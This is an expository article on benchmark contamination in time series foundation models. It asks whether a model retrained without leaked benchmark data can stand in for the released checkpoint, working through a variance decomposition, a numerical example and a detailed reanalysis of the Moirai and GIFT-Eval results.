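# Whether a model retrained without benchmark data can stand in for the released model in benchmarking

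## Why evaluators retrain models without benchmark data

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, and a model's score means little if the problems were in its training data. Large models are trained on so much public data that this happens often, and outsiders cannot always tell when it has. Some evaluators therefore build a leak-free retrained model. They remove the benchmark's data from the training data, train a new model of the same design from scratch, and report its score in place of the original model's. Researchers have built such models for language, images, proteins and time series. Time series forecasting suits the practice best, because its models are small enough to train twice and its public datasets are few enough that developers keep reusing them.

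### From corpus to checkpoint

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts a large, general body of data well. *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) describes the pretraining of a family of forecasting models from Amazon. Their pretraining corpus, meaning all the data a model learns from before release, drew on 28 public datasets with about 890,000 series on electricity use, taxi rides, web traffic, weather and other subjects. The team made 10 million training series by blending up to three of these real series at a time, and added 1 million artificial series. Training sampled the blended and artificial series in a ratio of 9 to 1. The data mixture is the choice of which sources go into the corpus and in what proportions training samples them.

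The recipe is everything else that a developer fixes before a run, except the random seed. It includes the code, the schedule, the architecture (the model's internal layout, here a language model design called T5) and the hyperparameters (settings that the developer chooses and the model does not learn). Ansari and colleagues trained with batches of 256 sequences for 200,000 update steps, and lowered the learning rate linearly from 0.001 to zero. The learning rate scales the size of each update. The seed is a number that determines a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. When a run ends, the developer saves the weights as a checkpoint. The released checkpoint is the one that the developer publishes for other people to use.

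Chronos is a time series foundation model, a model pretrained on many series so that it can forecast series it was never fitted to. Zero-shot evaluation tests that ability on datasets outside the pretraining corpus. Ansari and colleagues set aside 27 datasets for this test, including Australian Electricity Demand, which has one series for each of five states, with half-hourly readings over about thirteen years. The model reads up to 512 past values, or about ten and a half days, and forecasts the next 48, or one day. The evaluator then compares the forecast with the recorded demand, often using the mean absolute scaled error. This score divides the forecast's average error by the average error from repeating the previous season's values over the series' history, so lower is better. If the model has never trained on Australian demand, a low error must come from patterns it learned from other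 data.

### Direct and indirect leakage

Direct leakage means that the pretraining corpus contained benchmark data, or other parts of the same series or documents. The second case matters in forecasting, where tests usually hide only the end of a series. GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark introduced by Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), reserves the last 10% of each of its 23 datasets for testing. Chronos-2 and TTM-R3-PT, which ranked first and fifth among the pretrained entries on its leaderboard in April 2026, had trained on some of the earlier parts but none of the reserved parts. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore did not regard their zero-shot scores as fully rigorous.

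Indirect leakage, where the training corpus lacks the benchmark data but contains closely related data from the same period or source, is harder to see. *Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Rodrigo and Ortiz forecast 2024 ridership on the Madrid metro with two models, neither trained on metro data. One model was trained on bus, road and train figures that stopped at the start of the metro test period. The other was also trained on those figures for the test period itself, and its average error was about 43% lower (248 against 439). Almost every training series rose and fell with metro ridership, so the experiment is close to a best case for leakage.

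Meyer and colleagues therefore diluted the signal by training a small transformer on 484 series, nearly all of them cash withdrawals and tourism figures, plus seven national stock indices. The model then forecast an eighth index, the S&P 500, through the crash of early 2020. In one version of the corpus the seven indices stopped in December 2019, and in the other they continued through 2020. Up to the first of May, the model with the overlapping indices had an average error of about 190, against 217 for the model without them. After that date the two were level. The overlap reduced error in eight of ten seeds, and its effect ranged from 37% less error to 5% more. This shows that information about the test period can leak through related series in a mixed corpus, but it is a weak guide to the size of the effect in a production model, which Meyer and colleagues call largely unknown.

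### Why clean test data is scarce

Meyer and colleagues read papers and sometimes source code to trace how developers had used each dataset and find out how much uncontaminated test data remains. An early version of the study covered 15 models and found that 7% of the datasets had not been used to train any of them. The later version covers 22 models and 401 datasets and puts the share at 6%, or about 24 datasets. The statistician Hyndman (2026) cites that figure in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, where he advises organisations to test on their own data and not to rely on public leaderboards. The 6% includes only datasets unseen by all 22 models. Any two of the models may well have more unseen datasets in common, but a leaderboard has to rank them all together.

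Meyer and colleagues found no developer who trained and tested on the same data within one study, but problems arise when models from different studies are compared. Australian Electricity Demand, a set of five half-hourly series, is test data for Chronos and Google's TimesFM. Moirai's developers trained on the earlier part of the series and tested on the rest. *Lag-Llama* (2023) lists the same series among its datasets, and Meyer and colleagues record them as pretraining data for Lag-Llama and Timer, so scores on this dataset cannot fairly rank Chronos against Lag-Llama.

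Different names make the overlap harder to spot. For example, the dataset Elecdemand is a subset of Australian Electricity Demand, from the same public archive, with every value divided by 1,000. A search for matching numbers would miss the duplicate, but a model that scales its input as Chronos does would receive the same sequence from both copies. Chronos divides each stretch of data by its own average absolute value, which cancels the factor of 1,000.

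The name "Solar" refers to different sets of series in Chronos's training data and in the GIFT-Eval benchmark. Ansari and colleagues pretrained Chronos on 5,166 series of American solar generation in 2006, at five-minute and hourly intervals. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists 137 series in GIFT-Eval's Solar test set, at ten-minute, hourly, daily and weekly intervals. But those 137 series come from plants in Alabama, which the national collection also covers. An appendix to *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) accordingly counts Solar among the test sets on which Chronos and a model called TTM-R2 had already trained. Developers can also lose track of their own training data. *Super-Linear* (2025), which presents a lightweight forecasting model, mistakenly listed Solar in the model's training corpus and had to be corrected.

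Benchmark designers also disagree about what counts as a leak. The competing benchmark *fev-bench* (2025) does not count a copy of a dataset resampled to a different interval as leakage. Meyer and colleagues argue that it is, since both copies record the same process and a good model should recognise the pattern at either resolution. The definition affects which data developers train on. The developers of *Tafsut* (2026), another forecasting model, selected training data separately for each benchmark, and for fev-bench they kept the original solar data where GIFT-Eval called for copies filtered for Alabama. They also compared series value by value and found copies of several fev-bench datasets among their candidate sources. Most evaluators cannot check this way because they lack access to the training corpus, so they depend on what developers report. The fev-bench benchmark also relies on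 these reports, because detecting training data from a finished model remains an unsolved research problem and is harder for numbers than for text.

New test data helps for a while. *It's TIME* argues that existing benchmarks mostly reuse old sources and introduces one with 50 fresh datasets. In *IND-Eval*, Haugland, Gulin and colleagues (2026) built an industrial benchmark from nine public sources. GIFT-Eval already uses three of them, including Solar. For the other six, the researchers found no documented overlap with the training corpora of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3, but they could not rule it out because developers had not fully disclosed those corpora. Live benchmarks, which score forecasts made before the actual values are recorded, avoid this overlap in new tests but do not resolve doubts about scores on older benchmarks.

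### Why a leak cannot be subtracted

It would be simplest to take the leaked data back out of the released checkpoint. The way training works prevents this. Write $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps and $B_t$ for the batch of data at that step. In its plainest form each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t),$$

where $L$ measures the prediction error on the batch, the gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which that error rises fastest, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Suppose an evaluator knew exactly which batches held leaked data and had stored every correction they caused. Subtracting those corrections from the final weights would still not produce the weights of a clean run, because each later correction depends on $\theta_t$, and the leaked batches had already moved $\theta_t$. Chronos adds a further obstacle, since its training examples blend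 up to three series and a leaked series may arrive mixed with clean ones.

Subtracting from the score fails for a related reason. The right amount to subtract is the gap between the released checkpoint's score and the score of the same model without the leak, and nobody has that second model. Research on correcting for leaks also needs a leak-free model for comparison. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) tests a way of countering leakage while a language model is answering questions. To create a known leak, the researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further after pretraining) on general instructions plus some benchmark questions, repeated up to five times. They also trained a clean counterpart on the same number of examples, none of them benchmark questions, to isolate the leak's effect.

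The obvious remedy is to retrain the model without the leaked data. OpenAI's researchers had searched for and tried to remove overlaps with their benchmarks from the training corpus of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (weights), but a bug in the filter left some in. They wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that "it was not feasible to retrain the model" because of the cost of training.

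They rescored the model on part of each test instead, leaving out every item that shared a run of thirteen words with the corpus. This flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy fell by three percentage points when they removed the flagged 29% of items. A model 25 times smaller, with far less capacity to memorise, showed a similar fall, so the researchers suspected that the flagged questions were easier. They could not prove this and marked the result with an asterisk. The corpus contained nearly all of several language modelling tests, leaving no usable clean part, so they reported no scores for those tests. Forecasting evaluators often face this last problem, because a leaked dataset tends to enter the corpus whole.

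They can also better afford to retrain a model without the benchmark data, which OpenAI chose not to do. The largest Chronos model, with 710 million parameters, was trained on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Aksu and colleagues published GIFT-Eval with a pretraining corpus of about 230 billion data points that does not overlap with the test data, and they trained a new model with Moirai's architecture on that corpus. The developers of Super-Linear, whose corpus shared three datasets with GIFT-Eval, trained an extra version without them. The two versions' scores differed only marginally, in both directions, and the developers concluded that the overlap had hardly affected the results.

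Super-Linear's developers retrained their own model with their own code and data. An outside evaluator has to reconstruct the training recipe from what the developer has published, and will often change the data mixture in other ways while removing the leaked data. Even a perfect reconstruction produces a second set of weights, while everyone else keeps using the first. If the new model scores worse, the leak may have inflated the released model's score, or the new run may just have produced a weaker forecaster. It is therefore unclear whether the retrained model's score measures the released model's ability.

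## What a retrained model's score can say about the released checkpoint

An evaluator who reports a leak-free retrained model's score in place of the released model's is making an inference from one set of weights to another. Written out, the inference has four premises:

1. The retrained model's corpus contained none of the benchmark's data.
2. All other differences between the two corpora have a negligible effect on the benchmark score.
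3. Differences between the two recipes have a negligible effect on it.
4. Chance differences between one training run and another have a negligible effect on it.

If all four hold, the retrained model's score is the released checkpoint's clean score, meaning the score the checkpoint would have had if it had not been trained on the leaked data.

An evaluator who assembles the new corpus can check the first premise, at least for direct leakage. The other three are claims about how sensitive pretraining is, and the objection that a new run may simply produce a better or worse forecaster depends on that sensitivity. Retraining can be informative even if pretraining does not return nearly the same model for every mixture, setting and seed, though the strong form of the objection is that it cannot be. Some arithmetic shows how similar the models need to be.

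### The gap as a sum of four differences

Write $L(D,h,s)$ for the benchmark error of a model trained on data $D$ with recipe $h$ and seed $s$, where lower is better. The released checkpoint's error is $L(D,h,s)$, and $D$ includes a leaked part $K$. The evaluator wants to know $L(D\setminus K,h,s)$, the error after the same training without $K$. What the evaluator can measure is $L(D',h',s')$, since the new corpus, recipe and seed may all depart from the originals. Going from the released model to the retrained one by one change at a time gives

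$$
\begin{aligned}
L(D',h',s') - L(D,h,s) ={}& [L(D\setminus K,h,s) - L(D,h,s)] && \text{leak effect}\\
&+ [L(D',h,s) - L(D\setminus K,h,s)] && \text{other data changes}\\
&+ [L(D',h',s) - L(D',h,s)] && \text{recipe changes}\\
&+ [L(D',h',s') - L(D',h',s)] && \text{run-to-run variation}
\end{aligned}
$$

The leak effect here is the error that the leak hid, so it is positive if the leak lowered the released model's measured error. Other data changes include sources that the evaluator could not obtain and sources added to replace $K$. Recipe changes include a learning rate that the evaluator had to guess because the developer never published it.

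The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds for any two models, but the evaluator observes only the left-hand side. If the retrained model's error is 0.06 higher, the leak effect may be the full 0.06. It may also be zero, if a badly chosen learning rate caused the whole gap, or 0.10, if a better recipe lowered the retrained model's error by 0.04.

The retrained score equals the clean score exactly when the three non-leak terms add up to zero, either because each is zero or because they cancel. The size of each term depends on the order of the changes. For example, if a new learning rate does more harm on the new corpus than on the old one, the recipe term is larger when the data change comes first. The total does not depend on the order of these three changes, provided the leak is removed before anything else changes.

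### Claims about a checkpoint and claims about a recipe

The retrained run $L(D\setminus K,h,s)$ differs from the released run in more than the missing leak, even though both use the same seed. Deleting $K$ shortens the list of examples, so the same seed puts the remaining ones into different batches in a different order. The two runs therefore diverge even on the data they share, and the leak effect as written above includes some run-to-run variation.

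*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which studies how to predict what a model would have done with different training data, avoids this problem by fixing the initial weights and the contents of every batch. It removes an example by leaving it in its batch and multiplying its loss by zero, so the example no longer affects the weight updates. Any change in the final model then comes from the missing data. To do the same, a benchmark evaluator would need the original initial weights, the original data order and code that gives the same result every time. A developer might have kept all of these, but an outsider is unlikely to get them.

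Without them, as Ilyas and Engstrom point out, retraining can only show how a new model would behave on average, and not how a specific trained model would have behaved. They make the limit precise. Let $f$ be the score of a model trained on some dataset, which varies from run to run, and let $\hat f$ be any prediction of it from the data alone. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big].$$

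A better prediction can shrink the first term on the right to zero. The second term is the spread of runs around their own average, and no knowledge of the training data reduces it. This argument concerns data deletion in general, but it applies directly to benchmark leaks. An evaluator who knew the average clean score exactly would still not know what a particular run would have scored.

It is therefore better to define the leak effect as $\bar L(D\setminus K,h)-\bar L(D,h)$, where $\bar L(D,h)$ is the average error over all seeds. Research on memorisation already uses such definitions. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines memorisation of a document as the average performance on it of models trained with it, minus the average for models trained without it. *GUDA* (2026), a method for tracing generated images to groups of training data, also compares models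 trained with and without a group, and its developers call the comparison counterfactual only in "an operational model-level sense". Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, call the averaged quantity "architectural" because it describes an architecture rather than a specific model.

A claim about a training recipe is different from a claim about a checkpoint. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) calls the first the procedure and the second the artifact. "Models trained this way on this corpus have an average error of 0.76" is a claim about a recipe, and retraining is the natural way to test it. "These published weights would have had an error of 0.76 without the leak" is a claim about a checkpoint, which is the kind that someone choosing a model to download needs.

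The average leak effect can still serve as an estimate for the checkpoint. The evaluator adds it to the released checkpoint's actual error, which preserves that run's luck, meaning its error minus the average error for its data and recipe. This assumes that the leak helped the released run about as much as it helps an average one. The run-to-run term in the equation then becomes the retrained model's luck minus the released model's luck.

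Those two kinds of luck need not have the same spread. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained model as one draw from a distribution that the dataset determines. In a small artificial regression task, removing one training example changed that distribution more than removing any other. It made predictions much more variable from run to run but moved the average prediction only modestly, and removing a different example moved the average most. So an evaluator who measures run-to-run variation among models trained on the leaking corpus may get the wrong figure for the clean one.

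Training noise can affect results even when two models are trained identically except for leaked test questions. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ways of correcting inflated scores. They used pairs of language models with 8 billion parameters, trained identically except that one corpus had test questions inserted into it, and assumed that the clean twin's accuracy was the true score. The twins sometimes disagreed even about questions that neither had seen, so the researchers' simulated tests took the answers to all uncontaminated questions from the clean twin. This keeps training noise out of those questions, but the twins' answers to the contaminated questions can still differ because of the leak, chance, or both.

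### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a released forecasting model has an error of 0.70 and its leak-free retrained version has an error of 0.76. The evaluator followed the published recipe in full, so the recipe term is zero. In earlier experiments, differences between two such models had a standard deviation of 0.02 from data changes other than removing the leak, and 0.01 from run-to-run variation.

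If the two sources are independent, roughly normal and centred on zero, their combined standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{0.02^2+0.01^2}\approx 0.022,$$

and 1.96 times that is about 0.044. The best estimate of the leak effect is the whole gap of 0.06, with a 95% range of about 0.016 to 0.104. Adding this to the released model's 0.70 gives a clean score between 0.716 and 0.804.

Suppose a rival model with no leak has an error of 0.74. The released model's published error is lower, at 0.70, but the retrained model's is higher, at 0.76. The range includes 0.74, so the evaluator cannot rank the released model against the rival. The chance that the released model would still have won without the leak is roughly one in five. If the rival's error were 0.71 instead, the whole range would lie above it, and the evaluator could conclude that the released model's lead came from the leak.

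Matching the rest of the corpus exactly would narrow the margin far more than retraining more often. If both training runs are equally variable, averaging a hundred retrained models would reduce the margin only from 0.044 to 0.042, because it removes the retrained model's random variation but leaves the released model's variation and the data differences. With the corpus matched, a single retrained model gives a margin of about 0.020 and a clean score between 0.740 and 0.780, which is just enough to put the rival ahead.

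The weakest part of the calculation is probably the assumption that the other differences average zero. Reconstructions may be worse than originals on average, for instance because the evaluator has less data or has spent less time on tuning. If such disadvantages typically lower the score by 0.03, the estimated leak effect falls to 0.03, with a range from −0.014 to 0.074, and the best estimate of the clean score becomes 0.73. The released model is then slightly ahead of the rival at 0.74, and the evaluator can no longer be confident that the leak helped at all. Repeated runs would not reveal this bias, because it would affect all of them.

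A confidence interval can also be narrow because it leaves out a source of variation. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of leaks by training pairs of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to an existing language model. Each coding question depended on an arbitrary fact that one adapter had seen in training and the other had not. On database questions, exposure raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 3.22 percentage points (95% interval 2.78 to 3.66). Singh computed this interval by resampling the questions, and states that it treats the trained adapters as fixed and leaves out variation between training seeds. All the adapters used the same seed, so the estimate is less precise as a prediction of what the same training would do if repeated than as a measurement of these particular adapters.

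Singh's design largely cancels out chance differences in overall ability between the two adapters. Each adapter is exposed to a different half of the questions, so if one happens to be better overall, its advantage raises the leak's measured effect on the half it saw and lowers it on the other. A released checkpoint and its retrained version never swap roles, so any overall difference between them becomes part of the measured gap.

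### Four uses of a retrained score

How far the premises have to hold depends on what the evaluator wants the score for.

To report the released model's absolute score, the evaluator needs all four, but only to the precision at which the score is reported. In the example, the evaluator can defensibly report the released checkpoint's score as "about 0.76, give or take 0.04" if the estimates of variation are sound. Without the margin, 0.76 is only the retrained model's score.

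A claim about rank also requires all four premises, and the margin that counts as negligible depends on how close the nearest rival is. A margin of 0.044 makes no difference if the closest competitors score 0.60 and 0.90, but it makes the ranking guesswork on a leaderboard where several models score within 0.02 of one another. The evaluator also needs to know that the rivals' scores are clean, because contamination could have inflated those too.

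The leak effect is even harder to measure, because it is smaller and the same error is a larger share of it. In the example, the margin of error of 0.044 is about 6% of the clean score but 73% of the leak effect. It is easier to tell whether the leak helped at all than how much it helped, and the example is just about enough to show that it did. Published interpretations of such gaps tend not to compare the gap with the margin of error. After retraining Moirai for GIFT-Eval, Aksu and colleagues renamed the original "Moirai-Leakage" and attributed its better scores to the leak. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), the retitled version of the leakage study by Meyer and colleagues, cites that comparison as showing that leakage can strongly inflate performance. Both conclusions may be right, but they assume that the effects of other data changes, recipe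 changes and chance are all small compared with the gap. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, object that the comparison is between two whole corpora and is given without an interval.

Comparing architectures on common data does not involve the released checkpoint. The evaluator trains every architecture on one leak-free corpus, which need not resemble the training data of any released model. The training recipes need not match the published ones either, though each architecture needs settings that suit it. Because results also vary by chance, a careful comparison uses several seeds for each architecture. Aksu and colleagues gave fairness as their reason for putting the retrained Moirai in their main results, and that is a good reason for this purpose if the rival models are trained on the same corpus. The comparison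 then shows which architecture is better under those conditions. This is useful to a team about to train its own model, but a user choosing between published checkpoints learns little from it.

### How alike the two models have to be

For each of these uses, the difference between the two models' average errors on the benchmark only has to be too small to change the evaluator's or user's decision. Two models can have almost equal average errors even if their weights differ and they make different errors on individual series. The strong form of the objection, that pretraining must return nearly the same model, therefore sets a stricter requirement than any of these uses needs.

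A practical way to apply this is to work backwards from the conclusion. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, do so for a related problem. They compare a language model's accuracy on the published wording of test questions with its accuracy on private rewrites of the same questions. A model may do better on the published wording because it has seen it before, or simply because the rewrites are a little harder. They therefore write the observed gap as $\Delta=\tau+b$, where $\tau$ is the part due to exposure and $b$ is the gap that rewriting would cause anyway. Nobody can observe $b$ for a public benchmark, so they measure the same gap on newly written questions that no model can have seen, and allow the two to differ by up to an amount $\rho$. If the gap on the benchmark lies between $L_\Delta$ and $U_\Delta$, and the gap on the new questions between $L_C$ and $U_C$, then $\tau$ lies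 between

$$L_\Delta-U_C-\rho \quad\text{and}\quad U_\Delta-L_C+\rho.$$

They report the result for a range of values of $\rho$, so readers can see how large the mismatch would have to be to change the conclusion.

The evaluator can do the same for retraining without assigning a probability to the non-leak differences. In the worked example, those differences would have to lower the retrained model's score by 0.02 for the released model's leak-free score to match the rival's 0.74, and by 0.06 to account for the whole gap. The evaluator can then compare these thresholds with how much similar pretraining runs are known to differ. If they seldom differ by more than 0.005, the ranking and the existence of a leak effect are both safe conclusions, even though no two of the models are the same. If they often differ by 0.03, the ranking is unsafe, but the existence of a leak effect is still fairly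 secure.

How much a single retrained model can reveal depends on the model. In another experiment, Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned two small language models on arithmetic, with ten seeds for each version of the training data. One version included the published wording of half of 120 test questions, and a control version had only related practice questions. Seeing the published wording raised SmolLM2-360M's advantage on that wording by 2.0 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 3.4). For Qwen2.5-0.5B the estimate was 4.3 points, but the interval ran from −1.8 to 10.4 because its results varied more between seeds. Among the control runs, the standard deviation was 1.6 points for SmolLM2 and 6.1 for Qwen. At that spread, the difference between two independent Qwen runs has a standard deviation of about 8.6 points, twice the estimated effect, so comparing one leaking Qwen model with one clean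 one would have revealed almost nothing.

Retraining sometimes changes a model's score very little. *Super-Linear* reports that retraining its model without the overlapping datasets raised the scaled error on GIFT-Eval from 0.857 to 0.863, or by 0.7%. It also compares the two versions on seven other datasets, none of which were among those removed. These serve as a rough control, since the deleted data should have had little direct bearing on them. The retrained version did better on four and worse on three, with changes in squared error ranging from a 1.1% fall on one set of transformer readings to a 5.0% rise on electricity use. An average over a benchmark as broad as GIFT-Eval should be steadier than a score on a single dataset, and the two measures of error are not directly comparable. Still, with one run of each version, a change of 0.7% is hard to distinguish from no leak effect. Either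 score is good enough for anyone who wants to know roughly how well the model forecasts, but the choice between them would determine whether it ranks above or below a rival at 0.860.

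## The Moirai forecasting model and its retrained version in GIFT-Eval

The software company Salesforce originally trained its forecasting model, Moirai, on some of GIFT-Eval's test datasets. Aksu and colleagues then retrained it on the benchmark's leak-free corpus and published both versions' scores on the leaked test datasets, so readers can check how much of the gap between the scores comes from the leak.

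### The benchmark and the two versions of Moirai

GIFT-Eval's 23 test datasets come from seven fields, including energy, transport, sales and healthcare. (The count was 28 in an earlier version of the paper.) Many of the datasets are used at several sampling intervals and forecast lengths, and each combination is a separate test, for a total of 97. Medium and long forecasts are 10 and 15 times the length of short ones. For traffic data recorded every five minutes, short, medium and long forecasts cover 4, 40 and 60 hours.

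The benchmark uses two measures of error. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages the size of each error as a share of the true value, so it can become very large when true values are near zero. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) scores the full range of outcomes a model predicts and the probabilities it gives them. Aksu and colleagues divide both by the score of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the previous season's values. A score of 1 is no better than that forecast, and lower scores are better. The benchmark ranks models by CRPS.

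Moirai's original corpus, LOTSA, holds 231 billion data points. Aksu and colleagues removed some of its datasets to use as tests and built their 230-billion-point corpus from the remaining 88. They trained small, base and large versions on it with Moirai's published pretraining code. Five of Moirai's six developers also worked on GIFT-Eval, so the team knew the original training process far better than an outside evaluator could. The main results list the retrained models as "Moirai", and the originals appear only in an appendix.

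### What leaked

The appendix covers five leaked datasets. Loop Seattle, M_DENSE and SZ-Taxi contain urban transport data, Restaurant contains visitor numbers, and Hierarchical Sales contains sales figures. Together they account for 17 of the 97 tests.

Three transport datasets make up nearly all of the leaked data. They hold about 38 million points, which is a quarter of the GIFT-Eval test collection but less than 0.02% of LOTSA. Meyer and colleagues describe the leak as 0.1% of the data, but that is roughly the size of the entire test collection relative to LOTSA, and most of the collection had not leaked. A dataset's share of the corpus is still a poor guide to its influence, because developers can sample small datasets disproportionately often.

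It is unclear whether the original Moirai trained on the test windows themselves or only on earlier parts of the same series, because Aksu and colleagues identify the overlap only by dataset and do not say where LOTSA's copies end. If Moirai trained on the test windows, it could reproduce the answers instead of forecasting them. Training only on the earlier parts would mean its score was no longer zero-shot, but its predictions would still be real forecasts, since ordinary forecasting models also learn how a particular series behaves from its earlier values.

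Familiarity with the earlier part of the data could explain the original large Moirai's whole advantage over the retrained version on short forecasts of hourly M_DENSE data. The original had a CRPS of 0.45 and the retrained model 0.59. DeepAR, a conventional neural network that Aksu and colleagues trained on the first 90% of each GIFT-Eval dataset, scored 0.46. Aksu and colleagues attribute the gains from leakage to memorised training data, but these scores fit either explanation.

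### Scores by dataset, size and horizon

The published comparison seems to contain two copying errors. The medium and long results for hourly Loop Seattle data are identical, in all six rows, to the short and medium results for hourly M_DENSE data. The M_DENSE figures match the paper's full results wherever the two can be compared, so the Loop Seattle figures are probably wrong. In the medium results for SZ-Taxi, the figures seem to have shifted down one row. The first figure repeats an M_DENSE result, and the MAPE scores for the retrained base and large models (0.64 and 0.60) differ from the full results (0.71 and 0.65). Moving the figures up one row makes the scores match.

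The table below omits the duplicated results and corrects the slipped ones. Each cell gives the original model's relative MAPE, followed by the retrained model's.

| Dataset and interval | Horizon | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop Seattle, 5 minutes | Short | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.67 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.83 |
| Loop Seattle, 5 minutes | Medium | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.42 / 0.83 | 0.33 / 0.85 |
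| Loop Seattle, 5 minutes | Long | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.50 / 0.78 | 0.46 / 0.81 |
| Loop Seattle, hourly | Short | 1.22 / 1.19 | 0.96 / 1.08 | 0.84 / 0.89 |
| Loop Seattle, daily | Short | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.51 / 0.49 |
| M_DENSE, hourly | Short | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.71 |
| M_DENSE, hourly | Medium | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.49 / 0.59 | 0.47 / 1.18 |
| M_DENSE, hourly | Long | 0.71 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 1.69 |
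| M_DENSE, daily | Short | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.67 / 0.63 |
| SZ-Taxi, 15 minutes | Short | 0.95 / 1.11 | 0.90 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.82 |
| SZ-Taxi, 15 minutes | Medium | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.65 |
| SZ-Taxi, 15 minutes | Long | 2.12 / 2.30 | 2.16 / 2.42 | 2.14 / 2.24 |
| SZ-Taxi, hourly | Short | 0.65 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.63 / 0.70 |
| Restaurant, daily | Short | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.76 |
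| Hierarchical Sales, daily | Short | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.52 |

The original model does better than the retrained one in 34 of these 45 comparisons, worse in nine, and equally well in two. The clearest evidence of a leak effect comes from the five-minute Loop Seattle data. At the medium horizon, the original's error falls from 0.75 to 0.33 as the model gets larger, while the retrained model's stays between 0.77 and 0.85. One would expect this if larger models retained more of the leaked data. CRPS shows the same pattern, with the large original model at 0.31 and the large retrained model at 0.65.

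The leak made almost no difference on Restaurant, Hierarchical Sales and daily Loop Seattle data. On daily M_DENSE data, the original model did worse than the retrained one at all three sizes. At the base size, the original's error was 0.78 and the retrained model's was 0.55. Exposure to a dataset should not normally make a model worse at forecasting it, so this gap of 0.23 most likely comes from something other than the leak, such as chance or a change in the training recipe. If so, the same causes could presumably produce an equally large gap in the original's favour, and most of the gaps in its favour are smaller than that.

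The gaps between the original and retrained models are largest for the large model on hourly M_DENSE data, mainly because the retrained model did badly. At the long horizon, the original large model's error was 0.49, only slightly better than the original base model's 0.53. The retrained large model's error was 1.69, much worse than the seasonal naive forecast and nearly three times the retrained base model's 0.61. Lack of access to M_DENSE cannot fully explain this, because the smaller retrained models lacked it too. The large model may have had a bad run, too little training or unsuitable settings, and training it again with another seed would have been an obvious check.

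### The reanalysis by Meyer and colleagues

Meyer and colleagues used these results to estimate how much leakage improves a forecasting model's score. They averaged the MAPE gaps between the original and retrained models across the four combinations of dataset and interval with results at all three horizons. The original's error was lower by 8 percentage points on short forecasts, 15 on medium and 29 on long. The gap was 4 points for the small model, 13 for the base model and 34 for the large one. They concluded that leakage has a significant effect and that larger models are especially prone to it.

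Their arithmetic matches the published table, but the units are wrong. The scores are ratios to the seasonal naive forecast's error, so a gap of 0.29 means 29% of that error, not 29 percentage points of MAPE. Their headline range, from 7.6 to 59 points, also mixes two kinds of average. The lower figure averages all three model sizes on short forecasts, and the upper figure is for the large model alone on long forecasts. Separating the results by size and horizon gives a range from −1 to 59, because the small model did slightly worse with the leak on medium forecasts.

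The gap also depends on which datasets are included. Five other combinations have only short forecasts, and their average gap is almost exactly zero. Including them reduces the short-horizon gap from 7.6 to 3.3 points.

The effect remains once the copying errors are corrected. In the three combinations that still have usable results at every horizon, the average MAPE gap is 0.09 on short forecasts, 0.21 on medium and 0.30 on long. The CRPS gaps are smaller, at 0.04, 0.10 and 0.09. On both measures, the leak seems to help more beyond the short horizon, as Aksu and colleagues also concluded, but only the MAPE gap grows further from medium to long.

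The difference in average MAPE gap between the base and large models comes from the retrained large model's poor results on hourly M_DENSE. Without that dataset, the average gap is 0.06 for the small model and 0.18 for both the base and large models. This weakens the evidence that larger models gain more, although the original small model still seems to have benefited less than the other two.

Meyer and colleagues also cite a benchmark by Li and colleagues that accidentally included three datasets on which some of its models had trained. They report that these models' squared errors on the leaked datasets were 47% to 184% lower than those of the best models without that exposure. On clean datasets, the best foundation model led by only 0.3% to 14%. An error cannot be 184% lower than another, so the percentages are presumably relative to the smaller error. The comparison also uses different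 models on different datasets, and Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would use the same datasets. Their conclusion is more cautious than their account of Moirai. They write that significant effects have appeared only in isolated cases and that measuring them properly will require carefully designed training runs.

### What else changed between the two versions

The gap between the two Moirai models combines the effect of the leak with those of other data changes, recipe changes and chance. The other data changes may be small, because the new corpus is LOTSA with certain datasets removed and is almost the same size. This partly answers Yang and colleagues' objection that the comparison is between two whole corpora. But Aksu and colleagues do not list everything they removed or give the sampling weights. Removing a dataset also means that the model trains on the remaining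 ones more often, unless the developers reduce the total amount of training.

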